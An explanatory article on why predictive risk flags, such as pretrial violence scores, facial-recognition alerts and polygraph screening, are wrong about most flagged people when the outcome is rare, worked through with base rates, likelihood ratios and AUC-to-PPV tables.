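# Predictive risk flags: why screening people on weak indicators produces errors at scale

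## What a risk flag is and how its errors are counted

A predictive risk flag is a label that an institution attaches to a person because facts in that person's record have been associated with some harm in other people's cases. The person might do the harm, as with a violent offence, or suffer it, as with abuse at home. Someone such as a judge, caseworker, police officer or moderator then acts on the label.

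Risk flag systems make two kinds of error. They flag some people who would never have done or suffered the harm, and they miss others who later do or suffer it. There are several ways to count these errors, and they give very different numbers for the same system. Police forces, newspapers and statisticians also use the same terms for different measures.

Criminal courts are among the heaviest users of risk flags. According to Pollanen's *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), over one million US defendants are scored before trial each year. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department map of current practice, also includes prisons, jails, parole and probation. Human Rights Watch's *What is pretrial incarceration and what are its negative impacts?* adds sentencing and child custody. Outside the courts, insurers flag suspicious claims and hospitals use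 risk scores to decide who needs intensive care. Benefit offices, child protection agencies, border services, schools and AI companies run systems with the same basic design.

### From record to action

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for scoring people awaiting trial in the United States, is a convenient example because its publisher discloses every weight. Its makers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), and 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts now use it.

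A hypothetical defendant is 20, the police have arrested him for assault, and he already has another charge pending. He has no convictions and has never missed a court date. Each of these facts is an *indicator*. The PSA uses nine such facts to estimate three chances: that he will miss a hearing, that the police will arrest him again before his trial, and that they will arrest him for a new violent offence before his trial.

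The points tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 2 points on the violence scale for the current violent charge, 1 more for facing such a charge at 20 or younger, and 1 for the pending case. His clean record adds no points. The total, 4 out of 7, is his *score*. A computer adds the points because the organization's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to calculate scores by hand.

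*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk tools in the courts, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each indicator shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Most criminal-justice tools in use are of this older statistical kind, which is far from what most people now mean by AI. The review found only one real-world system built on more advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

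The *threshold* is the score at or above which a person gets the flag. On the PSA's violence scale it is 4, so the report to the judge will show a violence *flag* for the man. If he were 21, he would have 3 points and no flag. A defendant with the full 7 points gets the same flag, because the rules require courts to report the violence result only as present or absent, while the other two results appear on a scale from 1 to 6. No statistical procedure can determine where to set the threshold. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether a 45% chance of reoffending should count as high risk, or a 20% chance, and call the choice normative rather than empirical.

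The *action* comes last. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each jurisdiction to write its own policy matching scores to conditions of release, and leaves the final decision to the judge. On the report form used in Monterey County, California, supervision starts with court-date reminders and a duty to accept searches without a warrant. At the fourth level it includes two visits a month to pretrial staff, and the court can add a night curfew or GPS tracking. The score alone determines none of these conditions, so a policy can be bad even if its scores are accurate. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers (2023)* argues more generally that a prediction and the decision based on it are separate, and that each has to meet its own standard.

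Other systems follow the same steps. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, describes live facial recognition as software that compares each passing face with a police watchlist and computes a similarity score between 0 and 1. Some British systems raise an alert at 0.6, and officers near the camera decide what to do. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions (2019)* gives the example of an insurer that uses a model to estimate the probability that each claim is fraudulent, then examines the high-scoring claims more closely.

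### Detecting and predicting

The insurance claim is already true or false when the model scores it. But when a model scores the defendant's risk of committing a violent offence, that offence has not happened and may never happen.

*Risk Predictions*, a textbook chapter on medical testing, explains the difference between diagnosing a disease and predicting one with a dial that has a red sector and a spinning needle. When a doctor tests for a disease the patient may already have, the needle has stopped, and a better test can show where. When a doctor estimates the chance of a future stroke, the needle has yet to spin, so the doctor can only estimate the size of the red sector, which represents the risk. Even the best possible forecast therefore almost always falls short of ranking patients perfectly, a limit that doesn't apply to tests for an existing disease.

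A flagged person can be counted as an error even if the tool estimated his risk correctly. If a tool puts a man's risk at 30% and he harms nobody, the estimate may still have been right, since seven of every ten such men should harm nobody. But a flag is either raised or not, so if he was flagged, any count of errors includes him as a false positive.

A police force can stop the person behind an alert and check who they are, but it can't know how many wanted people walked past the camera without setting one off. According to the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, the only way to measure the share of watchlisted people whom the system recognises is to put known people, such as police officers, on a test list and send them past the camera.

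With predictions the gap is worse, because acting on a prediction can prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. Suppose the judge keeps the 20-year-old in jail until his trial. He then has no chance to attack anyone in the street, so nobody will ever learn whether he would have. In the records, a detained man who would have stayed peaceful looks the same as one who would not. For this reason, Severson and colleagues had to leave out every defendant who stayed in custody for the whole case when they tested the PSA in New Mexico. Milder measures also make errors hard to count. If the 20-year-old goes home under curfew and isn't arrested, the flag may have been wrong or the curfew may have worked.

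*Risk Predictions* says that a forecast is ideally checked with complete follow-up and with treatment that does not depend on the predicted risk. A court that acts on its flags breaks the second condition on purpose. The problem also carries over to later tools. According to *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, the data for training a model often depend on earlier decisions, so the model may have no outcomes for the kind of people those decisions shut out, and there is no guarantee that its guesses about them are any good.

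Even for people who go free, the recorded outcome differs slightly from the harm itself. The PSA's violence scale predicts an arrest for a violent offence. The data therefore omit an assault that nobody reports and count the arrest of an innocent person as an offence. A recorded event used in place of the actual outcome is called a *proxy label*.

### The four possible results

A hypothetical example that sets these difficulties aside shows how the errors add up. An agency scores 10,000 people, does nothing to any of them, and later learns without error what each one did. The outcome occurs for 1,000 people, or 10%, which is the *base rate*. The tool flags 70% of those 1,000 and 20% of the other 9,000.

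| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 700 (true positives) | 1,800 (false positives) | 2,500 |
| **Not flagged** | 300 (false negatives) | 7,200 (true negatives) | 7,500 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the tool flagged the person, and "true" or "false" indicates whether the flag matched what happened. A false negative is a person the tool did not flag but for whom the outcome occurred.

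Two of the standard measures each use a single column of the table. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, which here is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, which is 1,800 of 9,000, or 20%. Both measures group people by their eventual outcome, which nobody knows when the decision is made.

The third measure, *positive predictive value* (PPV), is calculated from the top row. It is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, which here is 700 of 2,500, or 28%. The other 72% of flags are wrong. Pollanen says judges most naturally care about PPV, since a judge facing a flagged person wants to know how far to trust the flag.

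So a tool that flags seven in ten of the people it is meant to find, and correctly leaves eight in ten of the others unflagged, is still wrong about most of the people it flags. The 1,800 wrong flags outnumber the 700 right ones because there are nine times as many people without the outcome as with it. If the outcome were rarer, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

The flag still helps distinguish people by risk. In this example, 28% of flagged people have the outcome, compared with 10% of all 10,000 people and 4% of those without a flag. The flag may therefore be useful for deciding whom to offer help, even if it is far too weak a basis for deciding whom to lock up.

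Descriptions of such tools often include *accuracy*, the share of all people whom the tool puts in the right group, but this is the least useful figure. Here, the tool is right about 700 plus 7,200 of the 10,000 people, or 79%, while a tool that never flagged anyone would score 90%. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts. Where fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that always predicts "no" is right more than 95% of the time.

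Real tools can also have a low false positive rate and still be wrong about most of the people they flag. Pollanen calculated these figures for the violence score of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, from 4,743 records in Broward County, Florida. Of the people in those records, 17.3% went on to a recorded violent offence. The high-risk label had a false positive rate of only 9.2%, but its PPV was 47%, so 53% of the high-risk labels were wrong.

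### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Writing about these systems uses "false positive rate" for both kinds of number. In May 2018, Statewatch's *92% false positive rate for police facial recognition system* reported that South Wales Police cameras had produced 2,470 possible matches around a football final in Cardiff, of which 2,297 were wrong. The headline figure is the share of *alerts* that were wrong (strictly, the division gives 93%). The statistical false positive rate would instead divide the mistaken matches by the number of innocent people scanned. With 170,000 visitors in the city, that rate was probably much lower.

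Two months later The Verge made the same mistake in an article about London's Metropolitan Police. It called the share of matches that were wrong, 98%, the false positive rate. The Verge then corrected the article, explaining that the term refers to how often a true negative comes back as a positive.

Police forces tend to quote the "false alert rate", also known as the false positive identification rate. The College of Policing defines it as the number of people wrongly matched divided by the number who pass the camera. It is very close to the statistician's false positive rate when hardly anyone in the crowd is on the watchlist. In the table of 10,000, the false alert rate would be 18% and the false positive rate 20%. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports a recent false alert rate for the Metropolitan Police of 0.0003%, from more than three million faces. POST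 gives the same percentage but calls it the "rate of false positives".

Three sets of police figures show a very large gap between the two ways of counting. The Oxford Circus figures come from Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology.

| Deployment | Wrong alerts | As a share of faces scanned | As a share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, London, February 2020 | 7 | 0.081% of 8,600 | 87.5% of 8 |
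| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | 10 | 0.0003% of over 3 million | 0.5% of 2,077 |
| Western Australia Police trial, 2026 | 9 | 0.00065% of 1,380,882 | 3.08% of 292 |

Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, says that Western Australia's police quote the 0.00065% figure as their error rate and that Civil Liberties Australia disputes how they calculated it. Radar Digital's *Facial recognition in Australia* (2026) gives the 3.08% figure alongside it. Other headlines count errors per alert without saying so. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) put the cameras' error at 71% "of the time", but that was 71% of 1,427 alerts, not of all the plates the cameras had read.

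Big Brother Watch says the per-face figure misrepresents how often matches are false, and gives a good example. A force that scanned 100,000 people and got 17 alerts, all of them wrong, could report an error rate of 0.017%. But the share of alerts that are wrong is a poor measure of the software itself, because it also depends on who walks past. On a day when nobody on the watchlist comes by, every alert is wrong, however good the system. The per-face figure is useful to a passer-by who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake, while an officer about to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong.

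Below, "false positive rate" has only its statistical meaning, the share of people without the outcome whom a system flags. "The share of flags that are wrong" means one minus the PPV.

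## Why most flags are wrong when the outcome is rare

In the table of 10,000 people, one person in ten had the outcome. Many of the harms that institutions try to predict are rarer. Pollanen puts the rate of violent felony re-arrest before trial at 2–5% in most US jurisdictions, and often below 2% in New York City. Suppose the agency uses the same tool, with a sensitivity of 70% and a false positive rate of 20%, to predict an outcome that affects one person in 100, and then one that affects one in 1,000.

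| Base rate | People with the outcome | Right flags | Wrong flags | All flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 1,800 | 2,500 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 1,980 | 2,050 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 1,998 | 2,005 | 0.35% |

The number of right flags falls tenfold at each step because there are a tenth as many people to find. The number of wrong flags rises slightly because there are slightly more people whom the tool can only flag by mistake. The total hardly changes, so the agency's staff might notice nothing unusual about their caseload. In the bottom row, they would wrongly investigate 285 people for each person they were looking for.

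The tool is no worse when the outcome is rarer. In the bottom row, a flagged person is about 3.5 times as likely as the average person to have the outcome, compared with 2.8 times in the top row. But because the average chance in the bottom row is one in 1,000, a flagged person's chance is still only about 0.35%.

Much better tools have the same problem. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a blood test that never misses a case and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test gives one true positive and about ten false ones, so a person with a positive result has a 9% chance of being ill. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (Bulgakov and Turchin, 2026) states that PPV, called "precision" in machine learning, approaches zero as the base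 rate does, unless the false positive rate is extremely small.

### Odds before and after the flag

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the number of people who have the outcome divided by the number who don't. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99.

Let N be the number of people screened, π the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. There are N × π people with the outcome and the tool flags a share s of them, which makes N × π × s right flags. There are N × (1 − π) people without it and the tool flags a share q, which makes N × (1 − π) × q wrong flags. Dividing the first number by the second cancels N:

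right flags ÷ wrong flags = (π ÷ (1 − π)) × (s ÷ q)

The left side is the odds that a flagged person has the outcome. On the right, the first bracket is the odds before anyone looked at the flag, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times likelier a flag is for someone with the outcome than for someone without it. In words:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

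This is Bayes' theorem. The agency's tool has a likelihood ratio of 70% ÷ 20%, or 3.5, so a flag multiplies the odds by 3.5. At a base rate of 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3.5:9, which is a PPV of 3.5 ÷ 12.5, or 28%. At a base rate of 0.1%, they rise from 1:999 to 3.5:999, which is a PPV of 0.35%.

The same positive result is less likely to be correct where the disorder is rarer. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem* (Vrieze, 2016), a set of lecture slides for psychologists, compares one test at two clinics. The test finds 87.5% of patients with a disorder and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so its likelihood ratio is 8.75. Someone who tests positive has a 74% chance of having the disorder at a clinic where a quarter of patients have it, but an 8% chance at a clinic where 1% do. A psychologist who learned to trust positive results at the first clinic would usually be wrong to trust them at the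 second.

Likelihood ratios from separate tests can be multiplied only if the tests err independently of each other. Vrieze adds a second test with a ratio of 14, and at the low-rate clinic two positive results would then raise the chance to 55%. But he warns that such independent evidence is rare. It is probably rarer still in criminal records, where a past arrest, a past conviction and a missed hearing can all stem from one incident.

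Turning the formula round gives the likelihood ratio that a flag needs for a chosen PPV:

required likelihood ratio = (target PPV ÷ (1 − target PPV)) × ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate)

For a PPV of 50%, the first bracket equals 1, so the requirement equals the odds against the outcome, which are 9 at a base rate of 10%, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%.

Finding more of the people with the outcome does little to meet such a requirement. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a tool with a false positive rate of 20% cannot have a likelihood ratio above 5. At a base rate of 1%, a tool with 70% sensitivity needs a false positive rate of no more than 0.7% for half its flags to be correct. An agency can lower the false positive rate by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people it wants to find.

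Some tools do meet very high requirements. If the Metropolitan Police's cameras recognise even half of the wanted people who pass, the force's count of 10 wrong alerts in over three million faces implies a likelihood ratio of around 150,000. Nearly all the alerts were therefore right, even though wanted people were very rare in the crowd. A camera compares a face with a photograph that either shows the same person or doesn't. Bayes' theorem gives the standard that facts in a file would have to reach, but we need evidence to know whether they can separate future offenders from everyone else anything like as sharply.

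### When flagging nobody is more accurate

Psychologists have known about this problem for 70 years. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. A year later, Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave the first full statement of the problem in psychology, in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Psychologists were then using test scores to help classify patients and choose their treatment. Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They added that nobody could check this for most published tests, because researchers almost never reported base rates.

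For any outcome that affects fewer than half the people screened, deciding on the base rate alone means flagging nobody. That policy is right about everyone without the outcome and wrong about everyone with it. Using the tool instead adds one correct decision for each true positive and removes one for each false positive. The tool therefore makes more correct decisions only if its true positives outnumber its false positives, which means its PPV is above 50%.

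The agency's tool fails this test in every row of the table. At a base rate of 10%, using it produces 1,100 fewer correct decisions than flagging nobody (1,800 wrong flags minus 700 right ones), and at 0.1% it produces 1,991 fewer.

Published tests can also be less accurate than flagging nobody. The slides give results for the F scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire on which a high F score suggests exaggerated answers. In a group with a base rate of 45%, a cut-off of 100 classified 88% of people correctly, compared with 55% for flagging nobody. In a group with a base rate of 16%, the lower cut-off of 90 had a PPV of 38% and classified 74% of people correctly, while flagging nobody would have classified 84% correctly. The cut-off of 100 had a PPV of exactly 50% in that group, so it tied with flagging nobody at 84%, consistent with the proof.

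Total accuracy is still a poor goal, because it counts a suicide that a hospital failed to prevent and an unnecessary phone call as one error each. Vrieze shows how much the relative harm of each error matters, using a patient who has a plan for suicide but denies intending to carry it out, and whose chance of dying is about 1%. Suppose that failing to admit a patient who then dies does 225 units of harm and that admitting one who would have lived does 100. The expected harm is then 1% of 225, or 2.25, for sending the patient home and 99% of 100, or 99, for admission. If the death instead counts as 1,000 and the needless admission as 1, the expected harm is 10 for sending the patient home and 0.99 for admission, so the hospital should admit, even though 99 of every 100 such admissions would be unnecessary. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but a hospital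 can't make the decision from the base rate alone.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known worked example is about lie detectors. The US Department of Energy was using polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen staff at its laboratories for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the science and included a calculation for 10,000 imaginary employees, ten of them spies.

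The calculation assumes an AUC of 0.90. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The council thought 0.90 was better than polygraphs could achieve in practice. It calculated results at two thresholds, one set to catch most spies and the other to avoid flagging most loyal staff. The likelihood ratios and the last two rows of the table follow from the council's counts.

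| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| PPV | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Employees classified correctly | 84% | 99.5% |

At the first threshold, investigators would have 1,606 people to look into and no way of telling from the test which eight were spies. At the second, they would have only 41, but eight of the ten spies would pass and keep their access to secrets. The likelihood ratio is ten times higher at the second threshold, but 95% of the flags are still wrong. For half of them to be right, the ratio would have to be 999. The test is 99.5% accurate at this threshold, while clearing everyone without a test would be 99.9% accurate.

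The National Research Council then applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the threshold, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The odds formula gives the same answers, since the odds of guilt are 1 to 1 before the test and 5 to 1 or 51 to 1 after it. A detective who has seen the polygraph work on suspects may be right that it works on them, but that is no grounds for expecting it to work on a laboratory's whole staff. The council compared how a test's accuracy, its threshold and the base rate affect the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one, and found that the base rate mattered by far the most. Moving from suspects to staff multiplies that number by about 1,000.

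These figures depend on a simple assumption about how the scores of spies and loyal staff are distributed. The council warned against taking them literally, but expected any realistic alternative to give numbers of similar size. No one knows how many spies there are. The council noted that one major spy had been caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. It thought the true rate of serious threats in security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%, even allowing for many who were never caught.

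*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening their staff. It said screening might still deter some spies and prompt some confessions, because people believe the machine works. It recommended that agencies that kept the test use a failed result only to start a detailed investigation, never as the sole grounds for action against an employee.

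### How strong a violence flag would have to be

Pollanen applied the same formula to courts. He calls the result the "Likelihood Ratio Wall", and it holds for any method of flagging people, whether a points table, a neural network or a judge's intuition. These are the likelihood ratios he calculated for four levels of PPV.

| Target PPV | Base rate of 10% | Base rate of 5% | Base rate of 3% | Base rate of 2% | Base rate of 1% |
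|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.0 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 9.0 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

He estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6 at the thresholds courts use. With his base rates of 2–5% for violent re-arrest, their PPV would be between 4% and 24%. His typical case, with a ratio of 4 and a base rate of 3%, gives a PPV of 11%. A court that detained everyone with that flag would lock up nine people to prevent one of them from committing a violent offence, assuming detention does prevent it.

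The estimated likelihood ratio of 2 to 6 is less firm than the mathematics. Pollanen infers much of it from published AUCs: a median of 0.68 across 19 tools for predicting violent reoffending, and 0.64 to 0.66 for the Public Safety Assessment. But an AUC does not determine the likelihood ratio. In the polygraph example, the same AUC of 0.90 corresponds to ratios of both 5 and 51. A court could get a higher ratio from the same tool by flagging only the few defendants with the most extreme scores. Pollanen accepts this but replies that the flag would then miss most of the people who go on to be violent.

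He could calculate the likelihood ratio directly for one tool, COMPAS. In the Broward County data, its high-risk label had a sensitivity of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 9.2%. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (margin of error 3.1 to 5.8). At the county's high base rate of 17.3%, the label's PPV was 47%, just short of the 50% that Meehl and Rosen's test requires. The label therefore classified slightly fewer people correctly (81.9%) than flagging nobody would have (82.7%), though the difference is well within the margin of error.

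Pollanen applies the ratio of 4.3 to rarer outcomes and projects a PPV of 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. Nobody has observed these values. The Broward data use a broader definition of violence than an arrest for a violent felony before trial, and COMPAS might separate people better or worse on the narrower one. But for half the flags to be right at a base rate of 3%, the ratio would have to be more than seven times the one he measured.

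His 50% benchmark is more open to doubt. He takes it, as an analogy, from the standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not". The federal bail law requires "clear and convincing" evidence that a defendant is dangerous, which federal judges in a survey he cites put at about 75%. But a standard of proof does not translate directly into a PPV, because a judge could have very clear evidence that a man poses a 20% risk. For someone who thinks a 25% chance of serious violence justifies detention, the top row of the table is the relevant one. Even there, a tool with a ratio of 6 falls just short at a base rate of 5% and well short at 3%.

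### Why recalibrating the scores does not help

A tool has good *calibration* if its probabilities match what happens, so that of people scored at 10%, one in ten has the outcome. When the probabilities are wrong, the tool's makers often recalibrate it. For example, if only 12% of the defendants scored at 30% go on to offend, the makers can rescale the scores so that 30% becomes 12%.

Pollanen proves that recalibrating a score leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged. Let t be the threshold on the old score, and f the rule that turns old scores into new ones. Recalibration keeps people in the same order, so anyone who scored at least t now scores at least f(t), and anyone who scored below t now scores below f(t). A threshold of f(t) on the new score therefore flags exactly the same people. Sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same, and so do their ratio and the PPV. Some methods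 of recalibration also merge neighbouring scores into one. This can remove some thresholds, but it cannot produce a better trade-off between sensitivity and false positives than the original score allowed.

The proof assumes that the threshold moves with the scores. If a court flags everyone at 30% or above and keeps that rule after the recalibration, it will flag fewer people, and the ratio may well change. The court could have achieved the same effect by raising the threshold on the old scores. The proof also assumes that the same rule is used to recalibrate everyone's scores. Recalibrating men and women separately can change who ranks above whom, because it adds sex as an indicator.

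Recalibration is still worth doing, because a judge who reads a corrected risk of "12%" is better informed than one who reads "30%" about the same man. Making the flag itself more reliable requires indicators that separate people better, which more data of the same kind may not supply. Unequal policing, for instance, can lower the achievable ratio for the more heavily policed group.

### What detention hides

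All these base rates come from defendants whom judges released. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the rate of violence would be higher than 3% had all defendants been released. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to his analysis and gives three answers.

The first is that a judge needs to know the chance of violence if this defendant goes free, and the evidence for that comes from released defendants. He grants that the true base rate may be higher than the observed one, and says that this makes his analysis more conservative. But under his own formula, a higher base rate lowers the likelihood ratio that a tool needs, which makes his analysis less conservative. If detention keeps a lot of violence out of the data, the figure of 32 is too high, and the objection is right about the direction of the error.

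His second answer, about its size, is much better. He cites a study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang that compared defendants assigned to stricter and more lenient judges. By his account, it found that releasing people in borderline cases raised violent crime by about half a percentage point. Even if the true base rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required ratio would be about 16, still far above 6. But the study's estimate applies only to borderline defendants, whom some judges would release, so it cannot show what would happen if courts released the people whom every judge detains.

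We can get around that by asking how dangerous the detained group would have to be. A tool with a ratio of 6  produces flags that are right half the time when the odds of violence are 1 to 6, a base rate of about 14%. Suppose that courts detain three defendants in ten and that 3% of the rest are arrested for a violent felony. For the overall rate to reach 14%, about 41% of the detained group would have to be arrested for a violent felony if released, more than 13 times the rate among the others. With a ratio of 4, the figure is 60%. Courts detain some very dangerous people, but it is hard to believe that they make up that much of the jail population, particularly where people are in jail because they cannot pay bail.

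Detention can also distort the likelihood ratio, a problem Pollanen does not discuss. If judges detain most flagged defendants and release only those who seem safe for other reasons, the flagged people left in the data will be less dangerous than flagged defendants in general, and the tool will look less predictive than it is. Doubling both the base rate and the COMPAS ratio, to 6% and 8.6, gives a PPV of about 35%, three times his projection, but most flags would still be wrong.

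The third answer is a dilemma. If the people in jail are far more dangerous than those released, judges must already be good at spotting them without the tool. If they are not, violence is as rare as it looks and the flag is usually wrong. This argument is weaker where judges already have the tool's scores, because they may be spotting dangerous people partly with its help. The numbers in the second answer still support his conclusion.

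### Why people overlook base rates

According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat a test's sensitivity as if it were its PPV. The two are easy to confuse because "70% of violent people get the flag" sounds like "70% of people with the flag are violent". In the table's bottom row, the sensitivity is 70% and the PPV is 0.35%.

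Psychologists often explain the error by *representativeness*, which means judging how likely something is by how closely it matches a stereotype. In an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, retold in Scientific American, a neighbour describes Steve as shy, tidy and fond of detail. Most people guess that he is a librarian rather than a farmer, although the United States has more than 11 farmers for every librarian. A defendant's file can have the same effect if it fits the stereotype of a violent man, because the judge can't tell from it how many peaceful men have similar files.

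Training doesn't reliably prevent base-rate neglect. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found that many surgeons neglected base rates to varying degrees when they answered clinical scenarios. People sometimes make the opposite error and give new evidence too little weight. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* reports that the earliest experiments, led by the psychologist Ward Edwards, found this error, and that Kahneman and Amos Tversky's research on base-rate neglect came later.

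Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in the 1990s that percentages cause much of the difficulty, and that more people reach the right answer when they get the same facts as counts. One of the surgeons' scenarios shows why. A patient has a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a bone in the wrist, and has a positive result on a scan that detects 85% of such fractures and wrongly flags 25% of sound wrists. Few people can see the answer in those three percentages, because each describes a share of a different group. Out of 100 such patients, 5 have the fracture, and the scan flags about 4 of them. It also flags about 24 of the 95 who don't have it. So only about 4 of the 28 patients with a positive scan have a broken scaphoid. The counts already include the group sizes, so the reader only has to compare 4 with 24. A blog post from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM, 2011) advises doctors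 to talk to patients this way, by describing what they would expect to happen to 100 people just like the patient.

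## How well future harm can be predicted

At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be right. Few studies of real tools report likelihood ratios, and most give only the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. Tools that predict violence or suicide mostly have AUCs between about 0.65 and 0.80, which reviewers tend to call moderate or acceptable. To find out how many flags would be wrong, we have to convert the AUC into a PPV.

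### From AUC to PPV

Given a pair of people, one who will be violent and one who won't, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 gives the violent person the higher score seven times out of ten. A coin toss would pick the right person five times out of ten. Agencies have a different task, because they must decide whom to flag in a large group where almost everyone is harmless.

The conversion needs an assumption about how the scores are spread. The usual one is that the scores of people without the outcome follow a bell curve, and that the scores of people with it follow a second curve of the same width, shifted upwards. Let d be the size of the shift in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If we draw one person from each group, the difference between their scores also follows a bell curve, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above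 zero:

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2), so d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back to z. For an AUC of 0.70, Φ⁻¹(0.70) is 0.524, so d is 0.74.

If the agency sets its threshold to flag 5% of the people without the outcome, the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their average. The average for people with the outcome is 0.74 standard deviations higher, so the threshold is 0.90 above their average and flags 18.3% of them. That percentage is the sensitivity, and the likelihood ratio is 18.3 ÷ 5, or 3.7. At a base rate of 1%, the flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 3.7:99, which is a PPV of about 4%.

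The same steps give the other rows, all with a false positive rate of 5%.

| AUC | Shift (d) | Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | PPV at 1% base rate | PPV at 3% | PPV at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 14% | 2.7 | 3% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 18% | 3.7 | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 6.5 | 6% | 17% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 11 | 10% | 26% | 56% |

An AUC of 0.90 would be outstanding for a forecast of human behaviour, but at a base rate of 1%, nine in ten flags would still be wrong. Raising the threshold helps a little. At an AUC of 0.70, an agency that flags only one in 1,000 harmless people gets a likelihood ratio of about 9, but it finds fewer than 1% of the people it is looking for.

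The table assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not, so it is only a guide. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents*, a national study, reports one model with an AUC of 0.864 and a false positive rate of 3%. Bell curves would give that model a sensitivity of 37%, close to the actual 32%. The table is a poor fit for some of the suicide research below.

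### Violence

The largest body of evidence on violence tools comes from prisons and psychiatric hospitals. In *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled 73 samples with 24,847 people from 13 countries, followed for about four years on average. The tools designed to predict violence had a median AUC of 0.72. They flagged 92% of the people who became violent, and their median positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who became violent) was 41%.

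That PPV is far higher than the table's figures for a rare outcome, mainly because violence was common in these samples, with a median base rate of 32%. Fazel and colleagues counted anyone at moderate or high risk as flagged, which included 64% of the people who stayed peaceful. The flag was therefore weak, with a likelihood ratio of 92 ÷ 64, or 1.4, and it raised the chance of violence only from about 32% to 41%. At a base rate of 3%, the same flag would be right about 4% of the time.

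A narrower flag separates people better. When Fazel and colleagues compared only the high-risk and low-risk groups, the false positive rate fell to 28%, and their figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 3. But a parole board can't leave out people at moderate risk, who are the hardest to classify.

The low-risk label was more reliable. Of the people who received it, 91% stayed peaceful, compared with about 68% of everyone assessed. Fazel and colleagues therefore suggested using the tools to screen out low-risk people, but said the evidence did not support using them as the only basis for detention or release. The tools gave the low-risk label to only 36% of the people who stayed peaceful, which limits even this use.

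Fazel and colleagues point out that violence risk tools have AUCs similar to those of standard heart disease scores, such as QRISK (0.76 to 0.79) and the Framingham score (0.57 to 0.86). The main difference is that a wrong violence flag can keep someone in custody longer than necessary.

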